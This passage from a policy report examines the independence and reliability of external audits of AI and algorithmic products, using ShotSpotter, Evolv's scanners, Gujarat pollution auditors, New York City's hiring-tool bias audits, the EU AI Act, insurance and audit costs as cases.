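On these figures, anywhere from 13% to 95% of the alerts could have been gunfire, because officers couldn't settle 82% of them. SoundThinking (2024) told the Comptroller that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and ignored whether the system helps police respond quickly and save lives. It argued that revolvers don't eject casings, that shooters and victims leave the scene, and that most gunfire is never reported to the emergency services. It also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it said anyone could recognise as gunshots. The police made similar objections, and both are right that a missing casing proves little.

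But the same reasoning undermines the 97% figure, since a lack of complaints doesn't prove an alert true any more than a lack of casings proves it false. A fairer comparison uses only the alerts that somebody positively identified as false. These made up 5% of alerts in New York that June, against 0.36% for all customers in Edgeworth's 2022 figures. One month in one city may not be typical, but a fourteenfold difference is a reason to ask whether the company's error count includes all known false alarms. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) point out that Chicago's police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts, and argue that customers' error reports are no substitute for rigorous testing.

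The New York police contract had a similar flaw. It required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The company's score for Manhattan in February 2022 was 105 / (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. False alerts raise the score because they add to the number of alerts. Another 165 false alerts that month would have brought it to 90%.

ShotSpotter (2021) openly said that the 97% figure came from police departments' reports. Since then, the company, now called SoundThinking, has sometimes described Edgeworth's work more broadly. After the Comptroller's audit, a spokesperson told ASIS International, an association for security professionals, that Edgeworth had "independently verified" the figure. SoundThinking's *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* answers a question about tests for false alerts with a 0.5%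 rate that Edgeworth had recalculated from reported errors. Its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) denies that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable.

The company had also paid Edgeworth Analytics to critique a study by the MacArthur Justice Center, one of the company's critics. Edgeworth released the critique together with its first accuracy audit. Both reports may be right, but anyone relying on the audit should know about this other paid work for the client.

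### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv's scanners use sensors and AI to look for weapons as people walk into schools, stadiums and hospitals. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested them in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4 gave them 2.84 out of 3 in its public report. Evolv called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party", and its chief executive cited the score on an earnings call.

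The trade publication IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about NCS4's test of Evolv's scanners. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, Evolv paid for the test, drafted the scoring criteria and edited the report through at least 14 drafts. The scanners could earn marks for things like working LED lights, so a high average was weak evidence that they could find weapons. A private version of the report recorded that the scanners detected 53% of the knives tested, and none of some types, but the public version omitted this. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* gives the knife figure as 58% and adds that the scanners missed two small handguns.

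Evolv replied to IPVM that it had only commented on the drafts and had never asked NCS4 to change a score. But IPVM had found a message in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score, which NCS4 kept. Evolv also said that publishing the details would help attackers, and that customers could read the private version under a confidentiality agreement. NCS4 told IPVM that its evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It also said that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this one as "third party validation".

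Evolv has stressed that it didn't choose the evaluators, who were experienced security professionals. That is a safeguard, but a weak one if the client writes the criteria and has a large say in what the public reads.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving customers about its scanners. It alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reportedly reached 50%. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes a separate count about the NCS4 test. The FTC alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose that it helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

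Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The order forbids Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance or any testing of them, and requires it to let some schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv says that the case concerned past marketing and that the FTC didn't challenge the "core efficacy" of its products. That description is generous to Evolv, because the complaint, as Ferguson summarizes it, alleged that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

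Evidence from actual use is still limited. EFF, a digital-rights group critical of the scanners, reports that a trial in New York's subway produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. The false-alarm rate was therefore about 4%, but these figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed. Evolv now lists more recent outside tests, including one by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory. Readers have to request the reports from the testers or, in one case, sign a confidentiality agreement.

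The Evolv documents raise the question of whether NCS4 was lenient with a paying client. NCS4 was asking Evolv for conference sponsorship while the work was under way, but the documents can't prove that this affected its judgement. An experiment with pollution auditors in India comes much closer to measuring the effect of such a financial motive.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factories chose the auditors and paid them about $480 on average,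 less than proper measurements would usually cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially about $900.
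- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but repeat measurements showed that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

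The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group explain part of this, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so other factories had less reason to clean up.

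The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The rules also support each other. If nobody checks the work, a higher fee may just mean more profit for the auditor, and if factories still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive".

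### How much of this applies to AI?

An AI assessor paid by its client has the same conflict of interest as other client-paid auditors, and reputation and professional training don't necessarily remove it. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

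The effect is probably not the same size in AI assurance. Gujarat's audit market worked so badly that some auditors apparently didn't take the measurements at all. AI assessors may be much more honest than that, or less, and it's hard to know which without routine repeat tests of their work.

Repeat tests would also be harder to run on AI systems than in pollution audits. Two pollution auditors can measure the same chemical with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit, whereas two chatbot testers may choose different questions, define a wrong answer differently and test different versions. For a practical check, the first assessor would keep the tested version, the questions and all the answers. A second firm could then rerun some of the questions, re-mark some of the answers and look for important risks that the first assessor left out. If each check cost half as much as the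 original assessment, checking one in five assessments would add about 10% to the total cost.

The largest difference may be that Gujarat's audits were compulsory. Factories risked closure if they didn't submit one, so they couldn't easily avoid an auditor they disliked. An AI vendor that buys assurance voluntarily can stop buying it. The factories also cut their pollution because a regulator read the reports and punished the worst offenders. A more honest report on a chatbot will change little if no customer or regulator acts on it.

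Even without any reform, a buyer can ask what the assessment cost and how many hours it took. In Gujarat, the low price of audits was a sign that auditors weren't doing the work.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Readers mistaking a sponsored test for a neutral one | Cheap, but the conflict remains |
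| Banning assessors from assessing their own advice | Assessors approving their own work | The client has to pay a second firm to learn the product |
| Paying assessors from a pool | Clients using the fee to get a better result | Someone has to collect the money and set fair fees |
| Assigning assessors at random | Clients shopping for a lenient assessor | The assessor may lack the right expertise |
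| Reviewing assessors' work | Careless or dishonest testing | Extra testing, and more people with access to confidential material |
| Publishing the scope and exclusions | Readers taking a narrow result for a general one | Clients may commission less, and attackers may learn something useful |

Disclosing who paid would have helped Evolv's customers, who could not tell from the public report that Evolv had paid for the test. It would have helped much less with ShotSpotter, because Edgeworth said plainly who had commissioned its audit. Publishing an audit's exclusions isn't always enough either. ORCAA put them on the first two pages, and HireVue still called the case representative. A contract could require the assessor's approval for any public description of its findings, and ORCAA might well have used such a term to strike out "representative".

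Evolv's argument for secrecy has some merit, since a public list of the knives that a scanner misses, or of the attacks that work on a chatbot, would help people who want to cause harm. But a redacted public report can still state that the product failed an important test, and it misleads the public if it hides the failure in an average.

US law offers a precedent for banning self-review, since it restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but, as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress didn't adopt the idea. A strict ban on self-review in AI assurance would affect AIUC, which helps vendors prepare for its own tests.

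### Who should check the assessors?

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: supporting professional registration or certification for individuals, certifying methods such as a particular kind of bias audit, and relying on the accreditation of firms. Poor methods are a problem even when nobody has a conflict of interest. The government cites research suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm.

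It chose to start with individuals. Certifying methods can be slow and expensive, and comparable security certification has typically taken six months to a year. Certification could also freeze methods that still need to improve, or imply agreement on best practice that doesn't exist. Accreditation gives firms a recognised mark of competence, but few standards exist yet for accrediting them. Registration is difficult too, because nobody has settled what skills an AI auditor needs, and assessors mostly train their own staff.

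A consortium is now working on this. It launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS chairs it and techUK leads its industry advisory group. In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs require, and map the information that assessors need from clients. By late 2026 it was about halfway through that year. Professional certification is meant to come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

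None of the three British routes takes the choice of assessor away from the client. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and risked losing their certificates, but still filed false reports. Registration could work better if a professional body actually investigated complaints and struck auditors off, because each auditor would then have a strong reason to refuse a client's request. A voluntary code with no checks would probably achieve much less.

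The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Under the US think tank's proposal, AI companies could opt in to a fee system to fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign the auditors.

| Proposal | What someone checks | Who chooses the assessor | Main difficulty |
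|---|---|---|---|
| Professional registration | An individual's skills and conduct | The client | Few suitable qualifications exist |
| Certification of methods | A procedure, such as a bias audit | The client | Slow to obtain and quick to date |
| Accreditation of firms | A firm's competence and impartiality | The client | Few standards to check against |
| Federal clearinghouse | A firm's competence and independence | The clearinghouse | Needs a new public body and willing companies |

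The clearinghouse is the closest of these to the Gujarat reform, but joining the fee system would be optional. Companies with good products might join to demonstrate their quality, while those with something to hide stayed out. An optional system could still be useful if customers learned to treat staying out as a warning. The proposal mainly concerns developers of AI models. A version for commercial products would have to cover products as different as medical chatbots and credit models, so it would need to assign assessors at random within each specialism.

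Many of the people who argue about these rules would gain or lose from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a recent White House accord with AI companies for requiring independent assessors without defining who qualifies. She calls for minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her proposed rules would probably favour established firms like hers over new competitors, and none of them would stop clients from choosing their assessor. But she also wants the rules to be practical for smaller developers, and she is right that customers can mistake a narrow favourable report for a broad endorsement. BCS has an interest too, because it called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and already offers professional certificates in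 IT.

### The case for letting clients choose

Clients often know best what expertise they need. A bank with a fraud model and a hospital with a chatbot shouldn't be assigned whichever assessor is available. Learning a complicated product also takes time, and the client pays for that time again whenever the assessor changes. Duflo and colleagues accept this point and suggest that auditors with high start-up costs could stay with a client for longer than a year.

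Letting clients choose can also reward good work. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, even in Gujarat. A client that wants to find faults has good reason to hire a demanding assessor, and may share more information with one it trusts. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case, and HireVue did. If the main purpose of a test is to help the vendor improve its product, taking away the client's choice would add cost for little benefit.

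The buyer could choose the assessor, so that the assessor doesn't depend on the vendor for its next job. Fayetteville, North Carolina, commissioned its own study of ShotSpotter, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*. But buyers aren't neutral either, since few want to hear that they bought the wrong product. New York's police, a ShotSpotter customer, defended it against the city's own auditor.

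Stronger protection against client influence makes most sense when a report has to convince people who can't check the product themselves, such as a hospital's patients or rejected job applicants. The vendor could name several qualified firms and let an outside body pick one at random, with the fee fixed in advance. Another firm would recheck a sample of these assessments without warning. The vendor could still select for expertise but couldn't count on getting a friendly assessor, and the assessor would know that its work might be rechecked.

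## Who requires external assurance?

Companies rarely pay for outside assurance of an AI product unless a law, a customer or an insurer gives them a reason. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups. Its report *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* lists regulation, liability and market expectations as the main drivers of demand, and finds that demand is still low. So far, few laws require an outside assessment of a deployed product, and the best-documented of these has worked badly.

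### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer can't use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build most of the tools. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, though the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

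The audit is mostly simple arithmetic. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 women and 80 men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for race and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

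A ratio of 0.75 falls short of the four-fifths rule of thumb, and a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. But the city's law sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually have ratios close to 1. The audit isn't required to cover age or disability.

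### Did employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

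The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs don't count. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Since outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, they can't tell a violation from a legitimate exemption. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

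Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. However, people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

That can be a rational choice. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law is unclear on whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A discrimination case could cost far more, and the published audit might help the plaintiff win.

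### What is in the audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure because each audit can contain many ratios, and it shows that employers publish some unflattering results.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example above also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 24% (60/250) if the tool rejected them all and 44% (110/250) if it advanced them all. With the men's rate fixed at 40%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1.

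When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still makes a ratio of 0.85 hard to trust on its own. Auditors can also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although, according to the National Law Review, they have to justify this and still report the group's numbers.

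Some audits reflected little of an employer's actual hiring. The rules allow test data when there aren't enough real records, and 16% of the audit reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Four companies that used HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports that seem to share some underlying results. An employer that sets a higher cut-off score than the others could have impact ratios quite different from the pooled ones.

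### Who checks that the audits happen?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

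The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and did the ones with the duplicated HireVue results.)

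The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to check annual audits more carefully and use technical experts from another city office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, partly because of limited resources. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, which may be true for employers that publish audits, since the city now has a better way to review them. An employer that publishes nothing still faces much less risk of enforcement, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

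### Does the EU AI Act require an outside body?

The EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most of these systems the provider can do it alone. If an outside assessor is necessary, it must be a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated for the work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
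| Tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as those for identifying people remotely | The provider, if it fully applies the relevant European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, as part of the product's normal assessment | 2 August 2028 |

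These dates include the 2026 postponement, which also delayed the rules for regulated products by a year.

The hiring tools and credit models in earlier examples therefore need no outside assessment under the Act. Their providers will still put the CE mark on them, which buyers could easily mistake for independent approval. If a notified body was involved, its identification number appears next to the mark. The hospital's chatbot might need a notified body if its maker intends it to guide treatment, because EU law could then class it as a medical device. An ordinary customer-service chatbot isn't high-risk.

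A provider that skips the assessment or does it badly can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the authorities can order it to withdraw the product. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Otherwise, a notified body's certificate can last four or five years, during which a hosted model underlying the product may change several times.

Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, expects the Act's assessments to create "hard demand" for assurance. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance. The Act will probably create demand for consultants and tools that help providers assess themselves, but much less demand for third-party assurance in the strict sense.

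### US states in 2026

The main American measures of 2026 are about frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, or about the assessors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills, describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. Alongside the older New York law and the White House accord, they look like this:

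| Measure | Whom it concerns | What it does about outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use hiring tools | Requires a bias audit every year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Requires an independent audit every year and sets rules on access and publication |
| California SB 813 | Assessors | Has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards for them |
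| California AB 1405 | Assessors | Creates a state register and bars unregistered firms from selling AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Assessors | Has a legislative commission study how to license them |
| White House accord | Six frontier developers | Asks for an external auditor or evaluator, without legal force |

Only New York's law requires a company to have a deployed product assessed. California's register could still matter to firms that test ordinary products, depending on what the state counts as an AI audit. It would also give buyers one place to check whether a firm may legally do the work, though registration isn't proof of competence.

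Wahl describes a proposal in an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 to exempt developers from some lawsuits if an independent panel had approved their models. The exemption would have given developers a strong incentive to seek an assessment, but an injured person could have lost the right to compensation because a test missed the fault. Since a bounded test can rule out so little, the exemption seems a poor trade for the public.

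Another risk is requiring assessments before assessors know how to do them well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from a digital-rights group, warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. New York avoided this difficulty by choosing selection rates, which are easy to calculate but cover only a small part of what an applicant might ask about a hiring tool.

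### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

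1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

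As Desai objected, the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a specialist team months of access, while the other might pay an accountancy firm to read its policies.

In December the six companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start before the standards they are meant to check are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing.

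None of this requires anyone to assess products that other companies build on these models. A hospital shouldn't treat a developer's audit under the accord as evidence about the hospital's chatbot, because the chatbot also depends on the vendor's instructions, documents and software.

### What customers ask for

A customer can require almost anything as a condition of sale, and a vendor that refuses loses the contract. Purchasing requirements could therefore be more effective than a weakly enforced law. US federal agencies already generally buy cloud software that has gone through FedRAMP, a government programme in which outside firms assess a product's security. Many large companies ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report.

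Both are mainly about security, so neither shows that an AI product gives good answers. Demand for assurance of the AI itself is weaker. Wahl attributes this partly to buyers who don't understand the risks or don't know that anyone sells independent assessments. Wahl considers government purchasing an underused way to change this. Agencies could start by favouring products with independent assurance and later refuse to consider those without it. Partnership on AI also thinks pressure from buyers could get assessors better access to systems, though governments may have to require that access directly.

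It isn't clear how carefully buyers read the reports they ask for, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. The employers that posted near-identical HireVue audits met a legal requirement but could learn little about their own hiring from them. DLA Piper warns employers not to assume that an audit supplied by a vendor complies with the law, which suggests that some employers do. New York's police wrote a numerical target into their ShotSpotter contract, but used a formula in which false alarms improved the score.

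A buyer is more likely to get a useful report if the contract specifies what the report must contain. If a hospital buying a chatbot asks only for "independent AI certification", the vendor can supply an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which involves no test of the chatbot's answers. The hospital could instead ask for an outside test of the release it will use, on questions like those its patients ask, with the failures listed. Desai suggests that executives also check the assessor's expertise and look for safeguards that the assessment didn't cover. Someone at the hospital then has to read the report before signing. A small clinic may have too little bargaining power to demand this, and would do better to buy jointly with others or rely on a large hospital's requirements.

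### What insurers want, and what they sell

An insurer can use an assessment to decide whether to cover a product, what to charge and what to exclude. For instance, it might insure the hospital's chatbot only if an outside firm tests it every year, or refuse to pay for errors about children's doses until the vendor fixes a known weakness. If the hospital promised annual tests but didn't arrange them, the insurer might be able to reject a claim.

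In May 2026 Wahl wrote that most insurance policies were still "silent" on AI, meaning they didn't mention it. A silent policy that covers injuries caused by the hospital's services might also cover harm to a patient from the chatbot, but the hospital may not find out until it makes a claim. Insurers are now adding wording that either includes or excludes AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A deployer should therefore check its existing policies at each renewal.

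Some firms also sell specialist AI cover. Armilla sells liability insurance to companies that use AI, and performance warranties to AI vendors. AIUC sells insurance for agents alongside its AIUC-1 certificate. Combining insurance with testing creates conflicts of interest, but it has an advantage over ordinary client-paid assurance, because a lenient test can cost the testing firm money if that firm also has to pay when the product fails.

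Whether a performance warranty pays out depends on a measurement. Suppose a vendor's warranty pays out if its chatbot scores below 90% on a test of 300 unrelated questions. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 91% would fail this test about a quarter of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 89% would pass it about a third of the time. The warranty should specify a larger test, or the two sides will often be disputing results that are due to chance.

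In theory, assurance and insurance should help each other grow. If assessed products cause fewer losses, insurers can charge less to cover them, which gives more companies a reason to get assessed. Partnership on AI expects this to happen eventually, but concludes that insurance "is not a ready-made lever to promote assurance uptake". Insurers need reliable ways to measure AI risk before they can price it, and assurance still lacks most of these.

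Insurers may need thousands of customers to learn whether assessed AI systems lead to fewer claims. As a rough example, suppose one insured chatbot in 100 leads to a claim each year, and the average payout is $500,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per policy. If assessed chatbots led to half as many claims, the insurer could take up to about $2,500 off the price. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a year's claims, it would need about 4,700 assessed customers and 4,700 unassessed ones. By the time it had them, many of the products would have changed. Until then, any discount would rest mostly on the insurer's judgement.

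Partnership on AI also points out that insurance mainly deals with legal liability. An insurer loses money when a claim succeeds, so it has good reason to care about a chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose. It has much less reason to care about a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people who never learn why, because few of them will sue.

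## When is external assurance worth its cost?

An outside assessment is worth buying if the losses it prevents and the credibility it adds outweigh the fee, staff time, delay and false alarms. The prevented losses include only those from defects that the buyer's own tests would have missed. The added credibility depends on whether customers, insurers or regulators trust an outsider's report more than the vendor's own figures.

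### A worked example

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's chatbot is deciding whether to commission an assessment before release. All the figures in this example are invented:

- There is a 10% chance that the chatbot has a serious defect.
- The defect would cost the vendor £2 million in compensation and lost contracts.
- Finding it before release would avoid 80% of that loss.
- If the defect exists, the assessor has a 60% chance of finding it.

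The expected saving is 0.1 × £2,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.6, or £96,000. The vendor pays £40,000 in fees and staff time. If the chatbot has no serious defect, there is also a 10% chance that the assessor reports one anyway and the vendor spends £50,000 looking for it. The expected cost of this false alarm is 0.9 × 0.1 × £50,000, or £4,500, which leaves an expected net gain of £51,500.

But if the vendor's own testers would have caught half of the defects that the assessor finds, the expected saving falls to £48,000 and the net gain to £3,500. A week's delay could easily cost more than that. Whether the assessment is worth buying then depends on how much customers value the report. If it raised the vendor's chance of winning each of ten contracts by five percentage points, at £60,000 of profit per contract, it would be worth another £30,000. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made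 a similar case for voluntary assurance in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, arguing that customer trust may give companies a competitive advantage.

The chance of a serious defect is usually the hardest figure to estimate. The vendor may only need to know whether it is above the break-even point. Here, that point is about 5% if the vendor does no in-house testing and about 9% if in-house tests catch half the defects.

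The calculation leaves out losses that fall on other people, such as patients whom nobody compensates, so a vendor can reasonably decline an assessment that would be well worth its cost to everyone affected. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in an economic model of insured service providers, where an audit is worth nothing to the insurer alone, something to the provider and most to the provider's clients. The model is theoretical and covers a narrower kind of certificate, for preserving people's ability to do the work without AI. But it supports the idea that the people who gain most from an assessment often don't decide whether to buy it.

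### How much testing to buy

The assessor's chance of finding a defect depends partly on how much testing the vendor buys. If a fault affects 0.3% of answers, 300 unrelated questions have about a 59% chance of triggering it at least once. More questions help, but each extra batch adds less. Using the figures above, and ignoring the vendor's own tests:

| Unrelated questions | Chance of triggering the fault | Expected saving | Added by the last 300 questions |
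|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 59% | £95,000 | £95,000 |
| 600 | 84% | £134,000 | £39,000 |
| 900 | 93% | £149,000 | £16,000 |
| 1,200 | 97% | £156,000 | £6,000 |

If every 300 questions cost £10,000 to write, run and mark, the vendor should stop at 900.

The vendor could instead give the assessor deeper access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the two by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The best choice depended on the task:

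- To measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model.
- To detect a developer that passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one, access to the model's inner layers was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, seeing one inner layer made most of the difference, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly.

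For the first two tasks, Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers they had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. The results still suggest that a vendor that won't show a bias auditor its model's internals could negotiate by offering more data instead. Extra data is a poor substitute if the auditor suspects the vendor of tampering with the evidence.

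Limits on access can also save money. *Required Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, lists suggestions for making mandatory audits cheaper. One is to let auditors ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. This could suit a bias audit if the auditor can ask enough questions, but it would be risky if the client can choose which ones to answer.

### What assessors charge

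Public prices for AI assurance are scarce. One of the most detailed price lists comes from a certifier that couldn't yet sell the service. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) covers assessments by a notified body under the EU AI Act, but BSI was still working towards designation when it published the list. It charges:

- €6,535 to apply, for a company with up to ten sites
- €2,390 a day to assess the company's quality management system
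- €4,356 a day, for at least three days, to assess the technical documents and, where necessary, the datasets and models
- €2,720 or more a year to manage the certificate

A provider that needed five days of each kind of assessment would pay about €43,000 in the first full year. Small and medium-sized companies get discounts of 10% to 20%. The list prices are firm, but the number of days depends on the product and the quality of the provider's documents.

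Official estimates are much lower. In 2021 the European Commission expected verification to cost €3,000 to €7,500 per AI system, and a quality-system audit €1,000 to €2,000 a day. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts verification at 2% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI. BSI's three-day minimum for documents alone comes to €13,068, so the official range looks too low, at least for this certifier. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the old range but says there are "no reliable calculations" of what complying with the Act costs.

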